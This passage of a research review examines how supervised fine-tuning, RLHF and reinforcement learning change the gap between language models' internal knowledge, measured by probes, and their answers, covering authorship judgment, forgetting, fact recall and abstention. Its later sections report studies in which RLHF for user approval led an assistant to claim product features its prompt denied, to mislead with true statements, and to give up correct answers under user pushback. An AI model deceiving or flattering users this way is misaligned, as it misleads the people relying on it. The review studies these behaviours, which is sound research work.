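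Larger models may fail in a different way. In a pilot study with four commercial models, none called more than 16% of the AI chat messages "AI", whatever the prompt. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written those messages, and each recognised at most 14% of its own. GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings ranked the messages in the wrong order, with an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34 depending on the prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6's ratings reached 0.69 to 0.90. Opus therefore separated the two kinds of message fairly well, and mainly had its threshold in the wrong place. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) makes a stronger claim for the most capable models when the prompt has them list and weigh their evidence before deciding. The reversed answers could therefore be a weakness of models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, or of one-word answers.

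### What labelled examples could correct

If the models were wrong about AI style, a few correctly labelled texts in the prompt should help. Laubrock placed 2, 8 or 16 such examples before each text to be judged. Half were human and half AI, and none came from the same source as that text.

Two examples hardly helped, but 16 raised d' reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the short chats and in 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. The 16 examples changed the order, so part of the problem was a correctable mistake about which features point to an AI. In Qwen3 0.6B on the logic task, by contrast, four solved examples moved the threshold and left the order almost unchanged.

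But the examples did not undo the effect of post-training. On the short chats, they raised the base version of Gemma 3 4B from −0.21 to 0.48, but the post-trained version only from −0.72 to −0.27, which is still below chance. The post-trained model remained behind its base model in all five comparisons. The post-trained OLMo 2 lost its lead over its base model on the chats, because 16 examples raised the base model by 0.55 and the post-trained one by only 0.01. The effect of post-training was harder to correct than the base models' mistakes, although more examples might have corrected it too.

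### Is the training data to blame?

Laubrock proposes that SFT teaches a model to turn the information in its internal states into an answer, and that this helps only if the training data contain valid examples of the judgment. The results for negated statements fit this proposal, since the SFT data of both OLMo 2 and Apertus include thousands of true-or-false requests.

The same search found no requests to judge authorship. Five of OLMo 2's conversations matched the search terms but were about other things, such as a training script for an audio classifier. No conversations in the Apertus sample matched. A separate search in German also found nothing, but this is weak evidence because only 992 of OLMo 2's conversations are in German.

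Even a perfect search would establish only a correlation, and for the hotel reviews, a lack of relevant examples did not predict whether answers would get better or worse. Laubrock found no requests to judge whether a review was genuine either, yet d' fell from 0.45 to 0.08 in Gemma 3 4B and rose from 0.52 to 0.86 in Gemma 3 12B and from 0.06 to 0.50 in Qwen3. The base models had mostly trusted positive reviews more than negative ones, a tendency that accounted for 41–90% of the variance in their judgments. Post-training largely removed this tendency in most models but did not replace it with a reliable rule.

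### Changing the labels directly

To test the effect of training data, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model in five ways. Each run used the same 20,000 conversations from OLMo 2's original SFT data. Four of the five versions added 1,994 judgments of German news texts, and only the labels or the question differed:

- With correct labels, the model learned which texts a person had written and which an AI had written.
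- With stereotyped labels, the more formal half of the human texts and the more formal half of the AI texts both got the label "AI". Half of the labels were therefore correct.
- With random labels, the model could learn the question and the two answer words but no valid rule.
- With an unrelated question, the model judged whether the same texts were about politics, business or society.

The human news texts came from the Austrian daily *Der Standard*, and the AI ones from Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights. Laubrock ran each version three times with different random seeds. The table gives the average d' of the answers, with OLMo 2's official SFT checkpoint for comparison.

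| Test texts | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels | Unrelated question | No added judgments | Official SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out news | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.30 | −0.14 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 | −0.06 | −0.54 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.50 |
| Short chats | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

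Fine-tuning on about 2,000 correct labels made the answers nearly perfect on new texts from the same sources as the training texts. It also helped a great deal on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, which come from other AI models. The summaries are also from another genre. Fine-tuning on random labels or on the unrelated question had no such effect, so the gain didn't come from practising the answer format.

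Training on the same correct labels pushed the model's answers on the short chats below chance. The difference from training on random labels was −0.36 (95% interval −0.69 to −0.06). So correct training data can make a model's judgment worse on a kind of text where the same features mean something else.

The probes' scores hardly changed, so the gap changed mainly because the answers did. On the newspaper segments, the base model's probe scored 3.14 and its answers scored −0.14, a gap of 3.28. Training with correct labels cut this gap to less than 1. On the short chats, the same training widened the gap from 1.49 to 1.90, because the answers' score fell from −0.07 to −0.58 while the probe's fell only from 1.42 to 1.32.

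If the fine-tuned model judged chats by the standards of news, its answers should follow the scores of a probe for news authorship from one chat to the next. Laubrock trained such a probe on the held-out news in the base model and applied it, unchanged, to the 300 chats. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Word-frequency scores from the same news texts had a correlation of 0.32 with the answers and added almost nothing once the analysis accounted for the probe. This is good evidence that fine-tuning connected the answer to features that the base model already represented. Laubrock ran this test knowing that the chats came out reversed, but not how closely the individual answers would follow the probe.

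The stereotyped labels gave weaker support. AI texts were more formal than human ones in the textbook summaries and less formal in the other two collections, so the stereotype should have helped on the summaries and hurt on the others. It helped on the summaries, by 0.29 compared with random labels, but the declines on the other two collections could have been due to chance. The labels were also flawed, because the more formal half of the news contained more short texts and more texts by Gemma.

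The study does not explain why OLMo 2's official SFT made its answers worse. Training on the 20,000 background conversations alone left d' at −0.06 on the newspaper segments and −0.12 on the textbook summaries, while the official checkpoint scored about −0.5 on both. The official training used almost 50 times as many conversations and changed all the weights, and either difference could matter. Removing particular kinds of conversation from the full data, such as those in which the assistant talks about AI, would test the cause more directly.

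The training study also used only one base model. Nobody outside the project can check the main authorship results, because the texts are private. The newspaper segments come from only 14 articles, so the published intervals for them are probably too narrow.

### Evidence from other kinds of fine-tuning

Independent work on a different judgment supports the same conclusion. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an already post-trained model that could often decline questions with no valid answer. After they fine-tuned it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, the model made up answers to many questions it should have declined.

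Probes still separated answerable from unanswerable questions well at every layer. Probes trained before the fine-tuning also worked unchanged on the fine-tuned model. Only 60 training steps on examples of when to say "I don't know" restored much of the lost behaviour. Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to express its lack of knowledge but left the underlying awareness intact.

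The probe results support this, with the same reservation as for authorship. Questions with false assumptions may contain unusual combinations of words, and the main analysis doesn't compare the probes with a classifier that sees only the text.

The quick recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it came from the model refusing more questions of both kinds, answerable and unanswerable. On FalseQA, the test used for the probes, full retraining on "I don't know" examples raised the F1 score for spotting unanswerable questions from 56.5 to 68.6. But the difference between the model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions fell from 23.3 to 20.9 percentage points, so it was no better at telling them apart. On another test, RefuNQ, the difference rose from 17.1 to 32.5 points, which means the model did get better at distinguishing them there.

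Shi and colleagues also reset about a fifth of the model's parameters to their values before fine-tuning and then made small corrections. Averaged over five tests, the difference in refusal rates rose from 31.1 to 42.6 points, and accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed. The exception was again FalseQA, where the difference fell to 17.6 points.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) uses the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where fine-tuning lowers performance without erasing the knowledge behind it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) adds that accuracy at a single point in training isn't enough to tell this from real loss. A different prompt or brief retraining sometimes reveals that the knowledge is still there.

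### Why answers can change before internal states do

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this kind of forgetting. They trained small models on an artificial grammar in which every symbol could be written in six ways, then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six.

The models soon stopped producing the three missing forms. But for much longer, their internal states stayed almost the same whether the text contained a kept form or a missing one, and they could still use the missing forms in a prompt to predict what came next. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

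Luo and colleagues trace the difference to how the weights move. Their training algorithm changes each weight by roughly a fixed amount η per step, called the learning rate. If the training data keep pushing a weight in one direction, it travels a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and the distance is only about η√t. The time needed to cover a distance D is therefore

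steady push: t ≈ D / η

random drift: t ≈ (D / η)²

Tripling the learning rate should make a change happen three times sooner if a steady push causes it, and nine times sooner if random drift does. Across three learning rates, the loss of the missing forms from the models' output fit a steady push, while the decay of the internal states fit random drift. Fine-tuning pushed steadily against producing the missing forms, but nothing in the data pushed against recognising them, so that ability declined only through random drift.

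A small model trained on English and French behaved similarly. After fine-tuning on English alone, it stopped writing in French long before step 100, while its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after that. In Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of real code-writing models, Luo and colleagues saw the same separation only in limited cases. Their fine-tuning also differs from turning a base model into an assistant, because their data simply left out part of what the model had learned. The mechanism may help explain why Llama stopped declining questions, but it would not by itself explain why its answers about authorship were reversed.

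It also implies that long fine-tuning can eventually narrow the gap for a bad reason, by degrading the information the probe detects. Some internal signals may weaken much sooner. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning Qwen3 4B on school mathematics problems unrelated to harmful requests, the average score of a probe for harmful requests fell from 0.336 to 0.188 at one position in the prompt.

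## Does post-training help a model recall facts it already stores?

Most of the gains from fine-tuning described so far came from tests in which the model judged whether a statement was true. Users more often ask open questions, such as which country Bokaro is in, and the model has to produce the answer itself. Post-training can greatly improve a model's judgments of statements while doing little for its answers to open questions, and it can also make facts harder for the model to produce.

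### Judging a fact and producing it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes verification, which is judging a proposed answer, from generation, which is producing one. "Is Paris the capital of France?" tests verification, and "What is the capital of France?" tests generation. Generation is harder because the model has to pick each correct token from its whole vocabulary, whereas verification is a choice between two words. A verification question also contains the answer, so the model can use what it stores about Paris as well as what it stores about France.

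Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse when a question reversed the order in which the original text introduced two things, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig. This disadvantage disappeared when the question listed the correct answer among four options.

Verification, like P(True), is a model output and involves no probe. If a model verifies answers more accurately than it generates them, the gap is between two kinds of output, and a probe may be more accurate than both.

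A model that gets better at judging statements true or false may not get better at answering questions, because what it learns may apply only to those judgments. Supervised fine-tuning taught OLMo 2 and Apertus to take account of "not" when choosing between "True" and "False". That skill wouldn't obviously make them more likely to answer "India" when asked where Bokaro is.

### Verification comes first and lasts longer

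Davidson and colleagues used 150 invented facts to track both abilities during training, such as that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. These facts could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data, so the researchers controlled how often each model was trained on them.

They fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, on ten differently worded sentences per fact. After each pass through the data, they tested whether each model could name the cure, confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one. The training data did not include these questions. The verification score averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

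In all eight models, verification improved before generation. At some points in training, a model verified facts well above chance but could produce almost none of them. This gap usually shrank with more training, though it persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss could fall steadily the whole time, so a developer who watched only the loss would not notice the gap.

The researchers then continued training on unrelated facts. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models. Post-training is somewhat similar, since most facts from pretraining never come up in the new training data. If the same pattern holds there, verification tests will underestimate how much unaided recall a model has lost.

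In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence so that it gave a new answer. The models soon produced the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both. The new sentences did not rule out the old answer. This matters for probe studies too, because a probe that finds the old answer in a model's internal states has found an outdated fact rather than a correct answer that the model fails to give.

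A test on commercial models gave similar results. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right final score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, an average of 84%. The 34-point difference exaggerates the gap between recognizing and recalling scores, because guessing helps a model judge a score but hardly helps it produce one. A model that could produce half the scores, judged those perfectly, and guessed on the rest would average 75%. GPT-5.4 beat that by about 9 points, which is probably a real difference.

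These experiments show how models gain and lose facts, but Davidson and colleagues trained the models on plain sentences rather than the example conversations used in ordinary SFT. They also trained no probes, so they could not tell whether a fact that a model no longer produced or verified was still in its internal states.

### Which facts fine-tuning brings out

An older study, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to measuring what SFT does for facts from pretraining. The researchers first sorted questions by how reliably a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could answer them. They gave the model each question with ten different sets of four solved examples, and recorded one greedy answer and 16 randomly sampled answers for each set. The model always answered "Who founded Science of Mind?" correctly (Ernest Holmes),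 but never "Where is Benedict located?" (Hubbard County).

They then fine-tuned the model on questions from one group at a time. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, on new questions from each group. The first four rows show accuracy at the point in training when the model did best on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data.

| Base model's greedy answers to the training questions | New questions: always right | Sometimes right | Right only in random samples | Never right | All |
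|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| Sometimes right | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 | 43.6 |
| Right only in random samples | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 39.2 |
| Never right, even in samples | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 37.5 |
| Never right, after 50 passes | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 3.2 | 25.8 |

Fine-tuning can affect how well a model recalls facts it only sometimes gets right. Accuracy on questions about such facts was 69.9% after training on similar questions and 52.9% after training on questions the model had never answered correctly. The model also learned to answer 12.1% of the questions it had previously got right only in random samples. This is an improvement because, by definition, all its greedy answers to those questions had been wrong, although a different prompt might also have produced some of the correct answers.

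But fine-tuning recovered very few of the answers that the base model had never produced. If the model had stored many of these answers in a form that probes could detect, and SFT were good at bringing them out, accuracy on these questions should have risen well above the 0.4% to 3.2% in the table. This evidence is indirect, because Gekhman and colleagues used no probe, and the model may not have stored most of those facts.

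*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) also found that what a model already stores affects what it learns. A measure of latent knowledge from before fine-tuning was the best predictor of which codes for medical terms the model would learn, but it did not predict which codes the model would lose. The model began giving wrong codes for 24 of the 43 gene-related terms whose codes it knew at the start, and it was much more likely to lose codes for terms left out of the training data.

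### New facts can crowd out old ones

The last row of the PaLM table shows the result that made the 2024 study well known. After 50 passes through facts that were new to the model, its accuracy on facts it had always got right fell to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to their results, in which each share is a percentage of the training set written as a number from 0 to 1:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known facts learned) − 8.3 × (share of new facts learned)

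A model that learned a training set of only known facts would score about 44%, and one that learned only new facts would score about 29%. The model learned new facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the damage. Removing the new facts from the training set did too.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 8,000 known and 8,000 new facts, then tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on those facts reached 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new ones. Without the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the decline, not fine-tuning in general.

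They reduced the drop from about 15 points to about 2 with a method called self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and then trained on everything with an extra penalty:

loss = ordinary next-token loss + λ × distance from the saved copy's token probabilities

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which discouraged changes to the model's other predictions while still letting it learn the new facts almost as well as before. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, with a final accuracy of 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

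Kaplan and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 examples of real instruction data from Alpaca. They then measured its recall of facts that were related to the training examples but held out from training. AlpacaEval is a test in which another language model compares the quality of answers.

| | Recall of held-out facts at the end | Share of answers preferred on AlpacaEval |
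|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Training only attention layers | 86.0% | 47.2% |

This experiment is the most direct evidence here that instruction tuning can help a model produce facts it already stores. The highest recall in any run was 86.9%, almost 5 points above the base model. Ordinary SFT ended with lower recall than the base model, although the judge preferred its answers. Part of the initial gain may come from the model learning to answer in the expected form, and the experiment used only one small model.

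### Are the old facts lost or just out of reach?

A wrong answer after fine-tuning may mean that the fact is gone, or that another answer now scores higher. To find out what causes the errors, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Training on a million new facts cut accuracy on real places by 39 points with the realistic names, but by at most 4 points with the random labels. A shortage of storage would not explain this difference, since the model had to learn the same number of facts in both cases.

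A formula for a simplified memory shows why similar names would cause more trouble. The model represents each subject by a vector k and each possible answer by a vector u. When it learns one new fact, the score of answer y for an old subject changes by

η × [u(y) · (u(new answer) − ū)] × [k(new subject) · k(old subject)]

Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities before the update. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. The model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. A random label has much less effect on Milan.

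If "Greece" scores slightly higher than "Italy", the model gives the wrong answer about Milan even though its scores still contain nearly all the information needed for the right one. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some errors may be failures of recall. They found that the internal states for old places changed about twice as much with realistic names as with random labels, but a changed state can still contain the fact, and they did not train a probe to look for the answers.

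*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* tests more directly whether the facts survive. Its researchers trained a small transformer on facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers, such as their home towns, came from a different set. Recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then declined slowly. The old facts never reappeared in training, so the recovery must have come from information the model still stored.

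The researchers split the change in an old fact's answer scores into two parts:

change in scores = average change across similar old facts + change specific to this fact

The average change pushed all the old facts towards the new set of answers. Subtracting it removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which came from changes specific to each fact that gradually made the old facts harder to tell apart.

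They then tested OLMo 2 1B on facts it knew from pretraining. Recall of these facts again collapsed during fine-tuning. It recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and countries, but not when they were about the manufacturers of real products. In both cases, the researchers could restore recall of most of the old facts by splitting the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix into components and removing only the largest. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related work in which models became more likely to give newly learned answers even in unrelated contexts, as one would expect from such a general shift.

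This is strong evidence that much of the apparent forgetting in OLMo 2 1B was a failure of recall, but it may not apply to the 15-point drop that Kaplan and colleagues measured. In the OLMo test, the new answers never began with the same token as the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested old facts of the same kinds as the new ones, so the answers could overlap. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* found that in a simplified model of memory where old and new answers came from the same set, recall declined steadily and removing the shared change barely helped.

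### Counting answers that change

Developers fine-tune on far more varied data than these experiments used, so the amount of forgetting in released models could be quite different. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares almost 30 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after further training. Both versions answered the same questions from 12 benchmarks, and the paper counts how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right.

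Average accuracy hides these changes when they cancel out. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before training and 78 afterwards. It may have lost 12 correct answers and gained 10 others, although the average fell by only 2 points.

Some answers change through luck, since most of the questions are multiple-choice. If a model guesses evenly among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1). Harmon and colleagues multiply this by the later error rate to estimate how many right answers would become wrong by chance:

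(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

In the example with four options, this is 0.20 / 3 × 0.22, or about 1.5% of the questions. The corrected loss is 10.5% instead of 12%, and the corrected gain is 8.5%. The correction assumes that guesses before and after training are independent and that the model does not favour any option, though base models often do.

Harmon and colleagues call a change low if it affects less than 10% of the questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that.

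| Type of training | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Low to moderate, with peaks in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, especially in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, but moderate in general knowledge and high in culture | Moderate to high, mostly in mathematics and logic |
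| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low, except in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Varied | Varied |

Models thus lost the most on the kinds of question that depend most on stored facts and gained the most on those they can work out. Larger models lost fewer answers in instruction tuning. On this evidence, post-training helps models solve problems more than it helps them recall facts.

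How the researchers asked the questions also affected the counts. They gave base models solved examples, but asked instruction-tuned models to reason step by step without examples, so some gains in mathematics may come from the prompt. Some losses came from answer format. For example, a model trained on code gave a number instead of the option's letter. Harmon and colleagues used another language model to grade such cases, and they acknowledge that a right answer can become wrong without the model losing the fact.

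Multiple-choice questions also include the right answer among the options, so answering them is closer to verification than to unaided recall. Davidson and colleagues' results suggest that losses on open questions could be larger. Khalil and Mourad tested models without answer options and found large losses, but only in some models.

### Teaching a model to recall or to decline

Developers can also train a model specifically to make fewer factual errors. The model can do this by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer when it would probably be wrong. The two can be confused because both reduce the number of errors.

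| Invented example | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% |
| Learns to decline | 40 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| Learns to recall | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |

The model that learns to decline is the most accurate when it answers, and its users see far fewer errors. But it gives no correct answers that it didn't give before. Even if a probe could find some of the missing answers in its internal states, the model still doesn't give them.

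Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, made an early attempt to base the reward on what a model knows. They trained probes to predict, from the internal state at the end of a question, whether the model would answer it correctly. Such probes don't identify the right answer itself. Their predictions were correct more than 85% of the time in most cases, partly because the researchers used only questions that the model consistently got right or consistently got wrong.

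The researchers combined the probe's output with other checks, such as whether repeated answers agreed. They then used reinforcement learning to reward different behaviour for different questions:

- If the model was usually right, it got a higher reward for answering than for expressing uncertainty.
- If it was usually wrong, it got a higher reward for expressing uncertainty than for a wrong answer.
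- If its answers were mixed, a right answer got the highest reward, followed by uncertainty and then a wrong answer.

The training therefore aimed at both recall and abstention, but only the mixed questions, which made up 8–10% of the data, could directly teach the model to produce a fact it often missed. The reward model was also least accurate on these questions for all five models, at 58–78%.

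On TruthfulQA, four of the five models improved by 0.8 to 5.4 points, and one got slightly worse. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, all five gained 0.3 to 1.1 points. These gains provide little evidence of better recall, and Liang and colleagues did not report how often the models declined to answer. They also did not report probe results after training, so the study cannot show whether the gap between internal states and answers narrowed.

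Later experiments separate recall from abstention more clearly. The 2025 fine-tuning experiments by Cheang and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues trained models only to abstain. Kaplan and colleagues' 2026 self-distillation method targets recall by keeping known facts available during fine-tuning, but it does not train the model to recognise questions it can't answer.

A model that abstains on open questions may not abstain when asked to judge a proposed answer. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Nano, a small commercial model, refused most requests for facts about less widely covered topics, probably because OpenAI had trained it to. It was less likely to refuse when they proposed an answer and asked whether it was right. Its refusals prevent many wrong answers to open questions, but it may still confirm a wrong answer that a user suggests.

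## What do preference training and reinforcement learning add?

Supervised fine-tuning made most of the changes described so far. On OLMo 2's recall task, DPO and RLVR together removed only 10 further failures in 400 trials. But these later stages could still affect the gap a great deal, because they train by comparison instead of imitation, making some answers more probable than others. They reinforce the use of information in the model's internal states only if that leads to the answers the training favours.

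### How a reward can narrow or widen the gap

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

Suppose a shopping assistant's prompt includes the type of screen each television has. Half of the televisions have the OLED screen the customer wants, and a probe on the assistant's internal states perfectly separates them from the rest. The customer can't check the screen and is pleased to hear "yes". The table shows the average reward for two ways of answering.

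| Invented example | Reward for a correct answer | Reward for a pleased customer |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only for OLED screens | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Always "yes" | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Rewarding correctness narrows the gap because it pushes the model to base its answer on the information in its states. If the reward is for approval instead, it pushes the model to ignore that information, so the answers become useless even though the probe stays perfect. The two rewards would favour the same answers if the customer could check the screen before giving a rating. If the model trains only on writing code, neither way of answering about televisions is rewarded, so any change in these answers is a side effect of the coding training.

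Even a reward for correctness can only strengthen correct answers that the model sometimes gives. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all earn the same reward, so GRPO has no basis for reinforcing one over another. It would therefore be hard to use reinforcement learning to elicit facts that a probe ranks first but the model never generates, like those that Gekhman and colleagues found. DPO can avoid this problem if developers write the correct answer themselves and pair it with a wrong one.

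### Training for approval

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a shopping assistant much like the invented one. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech indifferent to the truth. Earlier work, including *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024), had raised the concern.

In each of 3,600 scenarios, a customer sees the prices of three products and asks for a particular feature. Only the assistant has the list of features. The researchers varied whether the list said the cheapest product had the feature, said it lacked the feature, or had no entry for it. They chose the cheapest product because a customer would be happiest to get the feature at the lowest price. They compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that aimed at immediate user satisfaction. Another language model classified what the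 assistant claimed about the feature.

| Llama 3 8B, % of answers | Claims "yes", before → after | Claims "unknown", before → after | Claims "no", before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| No entry | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

After RLHF, the assistant usually claimed that the product had the feature even when its prompt said the opposite. To summarise tables like this one, the researchers used Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories go together:

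V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of scenarios and k is the number of categories, which is three. For each cell of the table, we square the difference between the actual count and the count expected if the claims were unrelated to the facts, then divide by the expected count. χ² is the sum of the results. V is 0 if the claims are unrelated to the facts and 1 if the facts completely determine them.

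V fell from 0.575 to 0.269, a drop of 0.306 (95% interval 0.278 to 0.334). Applying the formula to the published percentages for Llama 2 7B gives a similar fall, from about 0.43 to 0.21.

V can fall because the model leans towards "yes" in general or because it separates the cases less well. The percentages above allow a rough check of which happened, using only the products that have the feature and those that lack it:

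d' = z(share of "yes" with the feature) − z(share of "yes" without it)

This gives a d' of about 2.3 before RLHF and 1.5 after. The criterion c, which measures bias, moved from about 0 to −1.2, a strong bias towards "yes". So RLHF mainly shifted the threshold, but the claims also became less sensitive to the facts. The calculation assumes bell curves of equal width, so the exact values are uncertain.

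The researchers also measured what they call the model's internal belief. They asked a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability of the first token of the response. These beliefs changed less than the claims did, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the facts so much as stopped reporting them. They express the separation as a Bullshit Index:

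index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). Some of the rise may come from the bias towards "yes", because a correlation tends to shrink when nearly all the claims are the same.

Despite the name, this internal belief comes from the model's output probabilities, so it is closer to P(True) than to a probe. The experiment shows that RLHF can make a model's claims in conversation differ from its answers to direct questions. A probe would probably still have found the feature, since it was written in the prompt, so RLHF likely widened the probe-answer gap. The study did not train a probe to measure this.

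The size of the effect may also be specific to this kind of training. Both the RLHF models and the shopping scenarios came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. RLHF increased paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) by 57.8% in the shopping test, but by 7.9% and 4.1% on two other sets of prompts. Paltering also makes the gap harder to measure. If an assistant praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks, each sentence may be true, and a comparison of true-or-false judgments would show nothing wrong.

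### Agreeing with the user

A model can also win approval by agreeing with a user who is wrong, which is called sycophancy. Many researchers attribute it to preference training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes instead that a model treats the user's view as evidence and gives it too much weight. In the paper's experiments, models were more likely to adopt a wrong answer when the prompt described the source of that answer as more accurate.

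The two explanations predict different gaps. If the model has learned to please the user, its internal states may still favour the correct answer when it gives the wrong one. If it treats the suggestion as evidence, its states may move towards the wrong answer too. A probe would then give the same wrong answer as the model, and there would be no gap.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the stage at which sycophancy appears. Their main tests used 13 checkpoints of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. They added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" to each question and measured how far it moved the model:

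lead = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

A suggestion can change the model's answer to the suggested one only if its push is at least as large as the original answer's lead. Counting changed answers can therefore be misleading, as two hypothetical models show.

| Invented example | Original lead | Push | Remaining lead | Changes its answer? |
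|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Yes |
| Post-trained model | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | No |

The suggestion moves the post-trained model twice as far, but this model keeps its answer because it started with a much larger lead.

The real models behaved somewhat like this. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by about two to twenty, so the post-trained models changed fewer answers after a single suggestion, even though it influenced them at least as much. Suggestions already influenced every base model. Base models moved further towards an answer from a professor than towards one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten comparisons of sources and wordings, the suggestion that had more influence on a base model also had more influence on its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases.

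Deference explains only part of this influence. A sentence that only mentioned an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half as much effect as a professor's endorsement of it.

The result was different in conversation, when the user responded to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models gave up 20% or less of their correct answers at nearly every level of certainty, and almost none of the most certain ones. The released models gave up more than half of their least certain correct answers, and between 6% and 52% of the most certain fifth.

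This behaviour was already present after SFT. Tülu 3, which was post-trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, gave way most often after SFT and less often after DPO. OLMo 2 gave way more often after DPO than after SFT, and more often still in the final model. The OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so only Tülu 3 allows a direct comparison between the base model and the SFT model. The opposite effects of DPO suggest that its training pairs, or the model it starts from, matter more than the method itself.

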